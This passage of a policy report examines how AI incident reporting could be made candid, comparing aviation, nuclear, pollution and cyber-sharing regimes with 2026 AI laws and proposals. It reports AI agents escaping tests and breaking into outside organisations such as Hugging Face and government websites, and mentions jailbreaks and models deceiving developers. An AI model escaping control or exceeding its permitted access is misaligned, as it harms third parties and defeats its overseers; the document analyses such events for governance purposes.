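In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that had publicly used enough computing power to be covered by SB 53. Any employee of a covered company can report a breach of SB 53, such as a misleading safety statement. But an engineer who reported a near miss like those in Anthropic's July search would have trouble showing that it threatened 50 lives, and might have to argue instead that the company had broken another law.

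The European Union's channel is open to more people. At the end of November 2025 the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the largest developers, launched a tool for reporting breaches. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that reporters can stay anonymous and still answer questions through a secure inbox, which gives investigators some of the benefit of NASA's phone calls. However, Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted at the launch that users would have no legal protection from retaliation until August 2026.

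The AI Office is also the regulator, and the FAA decided that people wouldn't trust it with confidential reports because it was their regulator. This may not deter an employee who thinks the company is breaking the law and wants a body with the power to act, but it is a poor arrangement for an engineer who wants to confess a mistake.

AI developers' internal reporting channels vary a lot. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a Berlin group that supports AI whistleblowers, calls the company's revised policy the most comprehensive among AI developers. Transformer's earlier article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), four of eight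 companies got full marks for letting staff report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, while three got no marks. When AIWI asked developers to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

There is very little evidence on how often people use these channels. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 anonymous disclosures from AI companies between March 2025 and February 2026, of which 16 concerned safety. It says these outnumbered all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. But AIWI selected the 30 cases, and they can't show how many people reported something inside a company and got a good response. Internal reports may be more common. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their policies, cites data from the US financial regulator showing that three-quarters of the whistleblowers it gave awards to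 had first raised their concerns at work.

SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised totals of staff reports every year from 2027. Like NASA's counts, these totals will be of little use for judging candour unless the state also learns how many reports came through the companies' own anonymous channels and what happened to them.

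## Confidential exchange between companies

In 1974, an airline whose crew had narrowly missed a mountain near Dulles warned only its own pilots. NASA avoided this problem by collecting reports directly from pilots. Companies can instead tell each other what went wrong, though they have less reason to do so when they compete for the same customers. American nuclear utilities have done it for more than 45 years, under an arrangement that relies on much more than confidentiality.

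### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects their plants. Most of its board members are chief executives of the companies it inspects, which seems likely to make it lenient.

The inspections are nevertheless thorough. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site every two years. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two weeks writing and reviewing its findings. About a third of the team are permanent inspectors, and the rest are on loan from the industry, some from other utilities just for that inspection.

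INPO gives the full report to the plant's owner and posts any lessons useful to other plants on a private website, without naming the plant. Each plant also gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5, and once a year INPO's president shows all the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but when the commission reported, no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

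*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes one chief executive's description of this meeting from Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*. The executive called it "management by embarrassment" and said that executives with the best grades "puff up and get a big smile on their face", while those at the bottom sit uneasily through a frank discussion of their problems.

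INPO at first circulated its plant reports throughout the industry. Rees read dozens of them and concluded that the inspectors were softening their criticism because chief executives were nervous about the risks of such reports. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, told the oil spill commission that the change had made discussion of problems more open and candid, though he had an interest in saying so. The evidence from Rees is about how bluntly inspectors write. It is weaker evidence that utilities volunteer their failures, since 20 inspectors can find many problems in two weeks without being told about them.

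### Why the utilities listened

A frank report can achieve little on its own, as Philadelphia Electric showed at its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Taylor and Wolak, again drawing on Rees, recount that INPO's inspectors found the plant's managers unwilling to enforce standards, and a year later found serious problems again. INPO's president then wrote the chief executive a stern letter and met the company's leaders in private, but the next inspection still found many problems.

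INPO then formed a panel of people from the industry, which harshly criticised the company's senior managers. The board pushed the top managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms. Peer pressure was not the only cause, however. By the time those managers left, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

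Other utilities cared about Peach Bottom because an accident there could have ruined them too. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The country could generate electricity in other ways, so one more disaster might have closed every nuclear plant.

A company's incentive to warn its rivals about a fault depends on whether an accident at one company would hurt the others. Suppose one of six companies discovers a fault that gives each of the other five a 2% chance of a serious accident. If any accident would cost every company 100, warning the others saves the first company about 5 × 0.02 × 100 = 10. If an accident would instead hurt only the company that had it, and bring each rival 5 in new business, a warning costs the first company 5 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.5. Confidentiality can make admitting the fault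 less damaging, but it doesn't give a company a reason to warn its rivals.

Bad grades also cost utilities money. The utilities insure their plants against damage and interruptions through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. It charges lower premiums for plants with top grades, which its staff can read in INPO's office but not copy. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and *Changing Business as Usual* notes that none had ever tried.

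Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave INPO more power, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

American nuclear plants produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became less likely after Three Mile Island, and the risk fell most at plants where it had been highest. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but they also point to changes in regulation, mergers between owners, and pricing that rewarded plants for running more of the time. There is no similar group of plants without such an organization to compare them with.

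INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, points out that INPO's standards are stricter than the regulator's. Any plant that falls below the legal minimum must therefore have fallen below INPO's standards first, and INPO failed to correct it in time.

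### Legal protection without peer pressure

The United States took almost the opposite approach to cyberattacks. It gave strong legal protection to companies that share information and put little pressure on those that don't. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious server. A company that follows the Act's rules is protected from lawsuits over sharing them. Officials can't base enforcement action against the company on what it shares, and journalists can't obtain the information through freedom of information requests. The Act also exempts these exchanges from antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers this exemption a possible model for AI.

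This is most of what AI developers could ask for. Sharing an indicator is also easier than admitting a safety failure, because an indicator describes the attacker and need not reveal that the company's own defences failed.

Even so, companies and agencies have made uneven use of the main federal exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing, which the cybersecurity agency CISA runs. It gained participants in 2019 and 2020, but the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found limited progress in the quality of the information (DHS OIG, 2022). Citing the inspector general's 2024 review, The Record reported that participation then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and that the number of indicators shared dropped by 93%.

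The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them. According to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*, the fall in indicators came mainly from one federal agency, which stopped sharing because of security concerns.

The total then rose from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. But a later DHS OIG report attributed most of the increase to one private participant, with an 89% share. Without that participant, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1 to 2 million.

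The Act's protections stayed the same during these years, so they can't explain the collapse or the recovery. They may still be necessary, since some companies might have shared nothing without them. But the exchange evidently depended on one or two of its more than a hundred participants.

The protections have since become less dependable. Congress had given the Act a ten-year life, and Friedman (2025), in *DHS inspector general raises concerns over CISA indicator sharing program*, reported that it was set to lapse on 1 October 2025. It lapsed during a government shutdown. Congress revived it in November until the end of January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026 without agreeing on a long-term renewal. A company's lawyers have difficulty approving a routine that depends on protection lasting a few months at a time.

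The gap of about six weeks in the protections in autumn 2025 could help show how much they affect sharing. A researcher could compare the indicators that companies shared during the gap with those they shared in the weeks before and after, leaving out the one dominant contributor.

### What AI developers have agreed to share

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share safety information. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary exchange, restricted to members, that covers three kinds of information:

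- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that someone could exploit in a model, for example through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for instance to improve their tests or monitoring. They aren't supposed to use a rival's report to build a more competitive product. In a brief published in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed nine safety and security uses.

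In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on requests about biology or hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with other AI developers next.

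Outsiders can't check how candid the companies are in the exchange, because the Forum hasn't published the agreement or said how many reports members have made. Outsiders also don't know whether all six companies share information regularly, whether members must report anything, or what happens to a member that receives reports but makes none. Felstead noted in 2025 that few details were public, and the February update gave no numbers.

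None of the three categories explicitly covers accidents inside a company. This gap matters for cases like those Anthropic discovered in July 2026. Claude's ability to break into real organisations' systems would probably count as a capability of concern, but the practical mistake was that people had connected a test to the internet while telling the model it was offline. That flaw was in how they ran the test rather than in the model, and it is the part other developers could most easily check for and fix. The Forum's first category includes "weaknesses", which might cover such a flaw if read generously. The Forum's May brief also recommends voluntary sharing for near misses, so members may already discuss them.

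The categories fit the prediction that rivals will disclose problems they have in common more readily than embarrassing ones. Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models and usually come from outsiders, so a company loses little by reporting one. The exchange could work very well for jailbreaks and still reveal almost nothing about developers' own mistakes.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried something closer to INPO's inspections in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Neither company had to report its own failures, because the other tested for them. But Felstead points out that they tested only models that were already public.

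AI developers have less reason than nuclear utilities to police each other. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015) lists what made the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations hard to copy: one accident that transformed the industry, regional companies that competed little, almost identical technology, and no trade secrets to protect. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. If one has an accident, some of its customers will probably switch to a competitor.

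Taylor and Wolak argue that banks lack the nuclear industry's incentive because people see finance as essential, which limits how far a backlash can go. AI may come to resemble finance in this respect as more businesses depend on it. A disaster at one developer would hurt all of them if it made governments halt all work on the most capable models. But nuclear utilities founded INPO only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

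### The antitrust worry

Developers also worry that cooperation between rivals could break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Judges automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They assess most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

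Felstead thinks judges would probably uphold most exchanges of safety information. But a candid report can also reveal commercial information. For example, if a developer tells its rivals that a failure will delay its next model by three months, they learn they will face less competition until then.

The legal risk grows if companies also agree on what to do about a failure. Suppose a developer tells its rivals that a model has shown a dangerous capability. If each rival independently decides to pause similar work, there is no agreement and little risk. But if the companies had signed a contract to pause whenever one of them made such a report, judges might treat the contract as an illegal limit on output, even if they had a good reason for it.

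Companies have little official guidance on which exchanges antitrust law allows. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Anthropic had asked for guidance on safety coordination earlier in 2024. Guidance wouldn't remove the legal risk entirely, since private companies and individuals can also sue and, if they win, can normally recover three times their losses.

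Felstead surveys several remedies. Congress could copy the antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would do so for information about risks from the most capable models. A 1993 law on joint research already requires courts to judge some collaborations under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the partners notify the agencies. The law doesn't cover agreements to limit output, so Congress would have to amend it to protect a joint pause. The agencies could also issue a policy statement, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014, or a company could ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan.

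It's doubtful that antitrust law prevents much sharing. The Forum's six members found a way to exchange information that the Forum says complies with the law, and the federal cyber exchange lost more than half of its participants while its antitrust exemption was in force. An exemption for AI is probably still worth having, if Congress drafts it narrowly. But if a developer reported an accident in which its model broke into another organisation, the exemption wouldn't stop that organisation from suing.

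### A proposal that covers accidents

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft followed incidents in which OpenAI's models broke into several organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat helped write the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's aviation reporting system as a precedent.

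SAFE's list of reportable events is much closer to developers' own accidents than the Forum's categories are. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* explains that members would report an AI system that enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. A belief that the target was a simulation would not exempt them from reporting. Members would have to preserve the evidence, including prompts, credentials and records of what the AI system did.

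Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

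Anthropic published its account of the July 2026 incidents six days after finding them. Under SAFE, its confidential report would have been due that same day, and the public one more than three weeks later. SAFE would therefore have added little to this disclosure. It would matter more for companies less willing to publish, although they could use the exception for "legal" constraints to delay.

The drafters want SAFE to be neutral, so that no single company controls its findings, but TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* objects that SAFE has no independent custodian to hold the reports. The draft would also admit government agencies as "non-controlling observers". If those agencies could read the confidential reports, members would be disclosing failures to officials who might punish them. The FAA tried to avoid this problem by having NASA run its reporting scheme.

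SAFE also offers no immunity. TinyFish quotes the draft, under which regulators and affected parties "retain their legal rights", and warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence that members preserve. Companies generally have to keep relevant records anyway once they expect a lawsuit, so the report itself may be the greater danger for them. A member would have to write it within days, before it fully understood what had happened.

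Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That is encouraging, but companies may find it easier to support a reporting scheme before they have an accident to report.

SAFE's best feature may be its mix of members. AI developers, cloud providers and companies that use AI agents could all belong, so more than one of them might have to report the same event. Staying silent would be riskier for a developer if its cloud provider was about to report the event. Denmark's reporting law put similar pressure on air traffic controllers.

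That works only if the developers join. When the draft appeared, Cybersecurity Dive noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reported that Amazon had just joined and Microsoft was contributing tools. In September the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and there is no public sign that anyone has adopted it since. Nuclear utilities faced an ultimatum to join INPO and an insurer that expected them to stay, but so far nobody has that kind of leverage over AI developers.

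## Confidential reports from companies to regulators

A company that confidentially reports a failure to its regulator is telling an agency that can fine it. The FAA thought pilots wouldn't trust such an arrangement, so it asked NASA to take their reports instead. Most AI reporting laws still use this arrangement. It has worked to some extent for American polluters, partly because inspectors might have caught them anyway.

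### What polluters confess

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower fines to companies that find and report their own violations. One part of an EPA fine takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other punishes it according to how serious the violation was. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, a company that meets all the conditions pays none of the punitive part. It must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it and before the agency or a plaintiff was likely to find out, and it normally has 60 days to correct it. Repeat offences and violations that caused serious harm don't qualify.

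*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared facilities that used this policy with facilities that didn't. It looked at whether regulators had recently inspected each facility or taken other enforcement measures against it, what legal protection it had, and how much pressure it faced from the local community. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently been through one of several enforcement measures, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported.

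Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's theory of self-reporting. They are weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because inspectors choose which plants to visit. If they choose the dirtiest plants, those plants will have more violations to report even if inspections don't make companies more willing to report them. Short and Toffel also couldn't count the violations that companies knew about but didn't report, so they couldn't calculate what share of known violations companies report.

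Companies tend to report small violations under the policy. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, 2004) compared these with violations that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were more often failures to file reports and less often involved emissions.

The structure of the fine may explain this. Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by running without a filter, and the punitive part of its fine would be $500,000. It pays $200,000 if it confesses and $700,000 if inspectors catch it, so confessing is cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above about 29%. A factory that filed a form late may have saved nothing, in which case the policy cancels its entire fine and it gains by confessing however unlikely an inspection is. An AI developer that skipped expensive monitoring to release a model sooner is like the factory without a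 filter.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance. Regulators shifted inspections away from these companies, which Toffel and Short think was justified. But disclosing a violation can then bring less scrutiny as well as a smaller fine, which might appeal to a company with worse things to hide.

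Evidence from price-fixing also favours immunity. In 1993 the US Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation began, and by its own account applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) found that discoveries of cartels jumped after the change and then fell below their earlier level, which is consistent with fewer companies forming cartels. But each member of a cartel fears that another will confess first. When an AI developer's model misbehaves on its own servers, no other company can report the failure first unless a contractor or cloud provider also knows.

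AI developers also have less reason than polluters to expect an inspection, because California's law creates no inspectors to visit their offices and read their transcripts.

### When the public can demand the report

Even a regulator that wants to keep a report secret may have to release it. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information", but judges disagreed for decades about what "confidential" meant.

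The leading case on voluntary safety reports concerned INPO, the nuclear utilities' own inspection body. INPO collected reports of significant events at its members' plants and gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on condition that the NRC didn't release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 Critical Mass, a group campaigning on nuclear power, asked the NRC for the reports.

Under a test from 1974, an agency could withhold a company's information if releasing it would probably make such information harder to obtain in future, or would cause the company substantial competitive harm. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept that test for information that companies have to provide. For information that they volunteer, it adopted an easier test, under which an agency could withhold anything of a kind that the company wouldn't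 customarily release to the public. INPO's reports met the easier test, so the NRC could keep them secret.

The majority reasoned that a company required to report will still do so if the public can read the result, though perhaps less reliably, while a company that reports voluntarily may stop. Critical Mass objected that the NRC could have compelled the reports. Another concern was that agencies would now accept information voluntarily just to keep it from the public. The majority replied that the Act doesn't oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Four judges dissented, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who would have kept the older test for both required and voluntary reports.

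The decision rests on a prediction about how companies behave, and the case supplied no before-and-after count of reports to test it. The prediction is plausible for INPO, whose members had reasons to share with each other anyway and could have left the NRC out. (Denmark's experience in 1997, when reports to its aviation authority halved after journalists gained access to them, gives it some support.)

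The Supreme Court extended much of this protection to compulsory reports in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because disclosure wouldn't cause the shops substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court ruled that information can be confidential even if disclosing it wouldn't cause such harm. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The justices left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues would still have required that disclosure cause some genuine harm.

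This means a US agency can probably keep an AI developer's incident report from journalists if it promises secrecy before it receives the report. But the appeals court in Washington decided in 2023, in a case about suppliers of execution drugs, that information isn't "commercial" merely because its release could hurt a business. Exemption 4 might therefore not cover a plain account of what a model did during a test. A developer that regularly publishes its own incidents could also find it harder to argue that it customarily keeps such accounts private.

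Exemption 4 applies only to requests made under the Act. It does not authorize an agency to withhold information from Congress. It also does not stop a plaintiff from demanding a copy of a company's report in a lawsuit, or the agency from using the report.

### The AI reporting laws

State law governs most of what AI developers must report in the United States, and the EU has its own regime. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the triggers and deadlines. The table adds who receives a report and what may happen to it.

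| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act; Illinois: SB 315 (both from 2027) | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Essentially the same as California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
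| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to an authority that can respond | State authorities | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Secrecy | Exempt from the state's public records law | Depends on each state's records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
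| Publication | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly report by New York's new AI office | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | In New York, $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Californian and European rules limit what the public can read but don't promise the company immunity. California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, and the attorney general is also the official who can sue. The rules therefore give a company some protection from press coverage but very little from prosecution.

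The penalties for failing to report an incident also differ widely. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. If California had a one-in-four chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected fine for hiding it would be at most $250,000. That sum is negligible for a large developer, although a public lawsuit might embarrass it.

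### Why California didn't count the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. US lawmakers have debated stronger controls since, but the breach didn't trigger California's reporting law. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that state officials considered the breach below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

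Three of the law's four triggers clearly did not apply. The triggers for stolen model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and the breach caused neither. The harm to Hugging Face was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

The fourth trigger, a model's deception of its developer, is more debatable. The law's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception doesn't cover an agent that escapes from another kind of test. OpenAI's agents got past internal controls, but that isn't always deception, and the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that an agent able to escape and hack a real company meets that standard, though a defence lawyer would answer that the harm was modest.

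The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois won't change this, because a 72-hour limit only affects events that companies have to report. Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly met the definition, which is roughly the same in all three states.

California may protect companies that report voluntarily less well than those required to report. Its exemption from the public records law covers reports of critical safety incidents, so a developer that volunteered a report of a near miss might have to rely on more general protections, such as those for trade secrets. By contrast, *Critical Mass* gave stronger protection to information that companies volunteered to federal agencies.

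### OpenAI's report to the EU

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

OpenAI may not have had to report the breach, because it didn't disrupt critical infrastructure and arguably caused no serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. However, OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which commits developers to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. The code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

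If OpenAI had not reported the breach, it would probably have faced the same investigation and also been suspected of concealment. The breach was already public and the victim could give its own account, so the AI Office would have known about it without OpenAI's report. A lawyer at another developer could still see the case as a reason not to report, because OpenAI was investigated after disclosing something it might have been entitled to keep to itself.

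The effect could be larger for a failure that nobody outside the company knows about. In the earlier worked example, reporting a failure brought a benefit of 4, a confidential report had a 10% chance of leaking and causing a loss of 10, and enforcement caused a loss of 4. If there were no risk of discovery, the developer would report the failure as long as it put the chance of enforcement below 75%. A single investigation probably wouldn't push its estimate that high. But the EU's fines are large. If enforcement caused a loss of 40 instead of 4, the developer would stay silent once it put the chance of enforcement above 7.5%, and one well-publicised case could easily raise its estimate past that point. A bigger fine for concealment would offset the effect, but only if the company thought somebody might find out.

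Companies' candour also depends on what the AI Office objects to. If it investigates companies because they reported, they will report less. If it investigates because a report left out important facts, they may report more fully, or they may wait until they have checked every fact. Waiting would undermine the code's system of early reports, in which a developer sends a short initial report and updates it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, because nobody understands an accident in the first five days. OpenAI has already apologised to Australia for waiting to finish an internal investigation before it shared preliminary findings about another breach. A regulator that wants early reports has to judge the first one by what the company knew when it sent it, and reserve its criticism for companies that fail to follow up.

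One case can't show whether the investigation has deterred anybody from reporting. The AI Office could help answer that by publishing how many reports it receives each quarter and how many concern events that were not yet public. A fall in the second number after autumn 2026 would suggest that it had, especially if outside researchers kept finding incidents at the same rate.

### The federal turn of autumn 2026

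No federal statute covers what state laws leave out. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a US developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a rule for its industry. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. But this rule covers threats to the company's own information systems, so it may not apply when the company's model breaks into somebody else's.

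The Trump administration's first approach was a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the end of September. Duball describes the result as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The White House took a harder tone in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted improperly on government websites. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. No new statute required the disclosure, so the main risk for a developer that refused would have been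 damage to its relations with the government, which is also a large customer, rather than a fine.

A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents. The next day, 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance on AI agents that escape their operators' control. It sets up channels for developers to report incidents and near misses to the three agencies, as Hoefer explains. The agencies also ask developers to keep tamper-proof logs, reconstruct what the agent did, and strengthen their controls before resuming work.

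NIST, CISA and the NSA are sensible recipients because none of them normally fines AI developers. NIST writes standards, CISA helps organisations defend their networks, and the NSA is an intelligence agency. In this respect the channel looks a little more like NASA's than the Californian one does. But voluntary guidance can't grant immunity, because it doesn't bind state attorneys general or judges. A company might also worry about what an intelligence agency would do with a report that its model is unusually good at hacking.

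The guidance's advice on detection may do more for candour. It recommends that developers set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them and work with independent auditors. A developer working with an auditor has less reason to hope that a failure will stay unknown. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the guidance the government's most detailed advice yet on securing test environments. However, the government hasn't settled how to share what it learns. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May with more than 400 participants, and its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists information sharing as future work.

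### Whom the November advice protects

The task force met again on 12 November. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how to get critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

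According to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, the task force urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It argued that existing security standards may be out of date now that AI has made attackers more capable. It also wanted clearer and less repetitive reporting requirements.

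Accounts differ on whether the advice reverses October's demand. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by a software company, presents it as a reversal, with relief for AI companies that disclose their own incidents. Reuters and CSIS describe narrower relief, for organisations that suffer AI-driven attacks, while developers get reporting standards. On that reading, Hugging Face would benefit but OpenAI would not, and October's demand on developers still stands.

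A developer will sometimes be both victim and culprit. For example, an agent may escape a test by exploiting a weakness in its developer's own network. The developer could call that a cybersecurity incident, report it in good faith and ask for the flexibility. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, where an AI agent is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system is the target, but they accept that one event can be both. Agencies will need to decide which part of such an event the flexibility covers.

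Relief from penalties for victims could still indirectly make developers more candid. A hospital that fears a fine for weak security may not report a break-in by someone else's AI agent. If it can report safely, the developer's failure is more likely to come out, which gives the developer a reason to report first. In the worked example, a developer facing likely enforcement preferred a confidential channel once the chance of discovery reached just 3%. Victims' reports alone might make discovery that likely, without any leniency for the developer.

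Twelve months is a short time for such a promise, because federal agencies usually have five years to seek a civil fine. A company that reports in the first year needs to know that the agency won't act on the report in the third year. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was also due to expire again in December, Reuters noted.

A more formal version may be coming. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), an article from the South Korean outlet iNews24, relays a Bloomberg report of 7 December that the White House plans a presidential memorandum on a safe harbour for reports of cyber threats. The memorandum would direct agencies to review their policies so that they can limit the liability of people and companies who voluntarily report incidents, including those that no law requires them to disclose. Agencies would have 12 months to act.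 Companies would still have to repair the damage and prevent a repeat.

Neither the task force's advice nor a memorandum would bind Congress. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* on 2 December that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules because of the agents' hacks. Cautious lawyers are probably aware that a committee can subpoena the documents a developer gave an agency in confidence.

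### Should regulators offer immunity?

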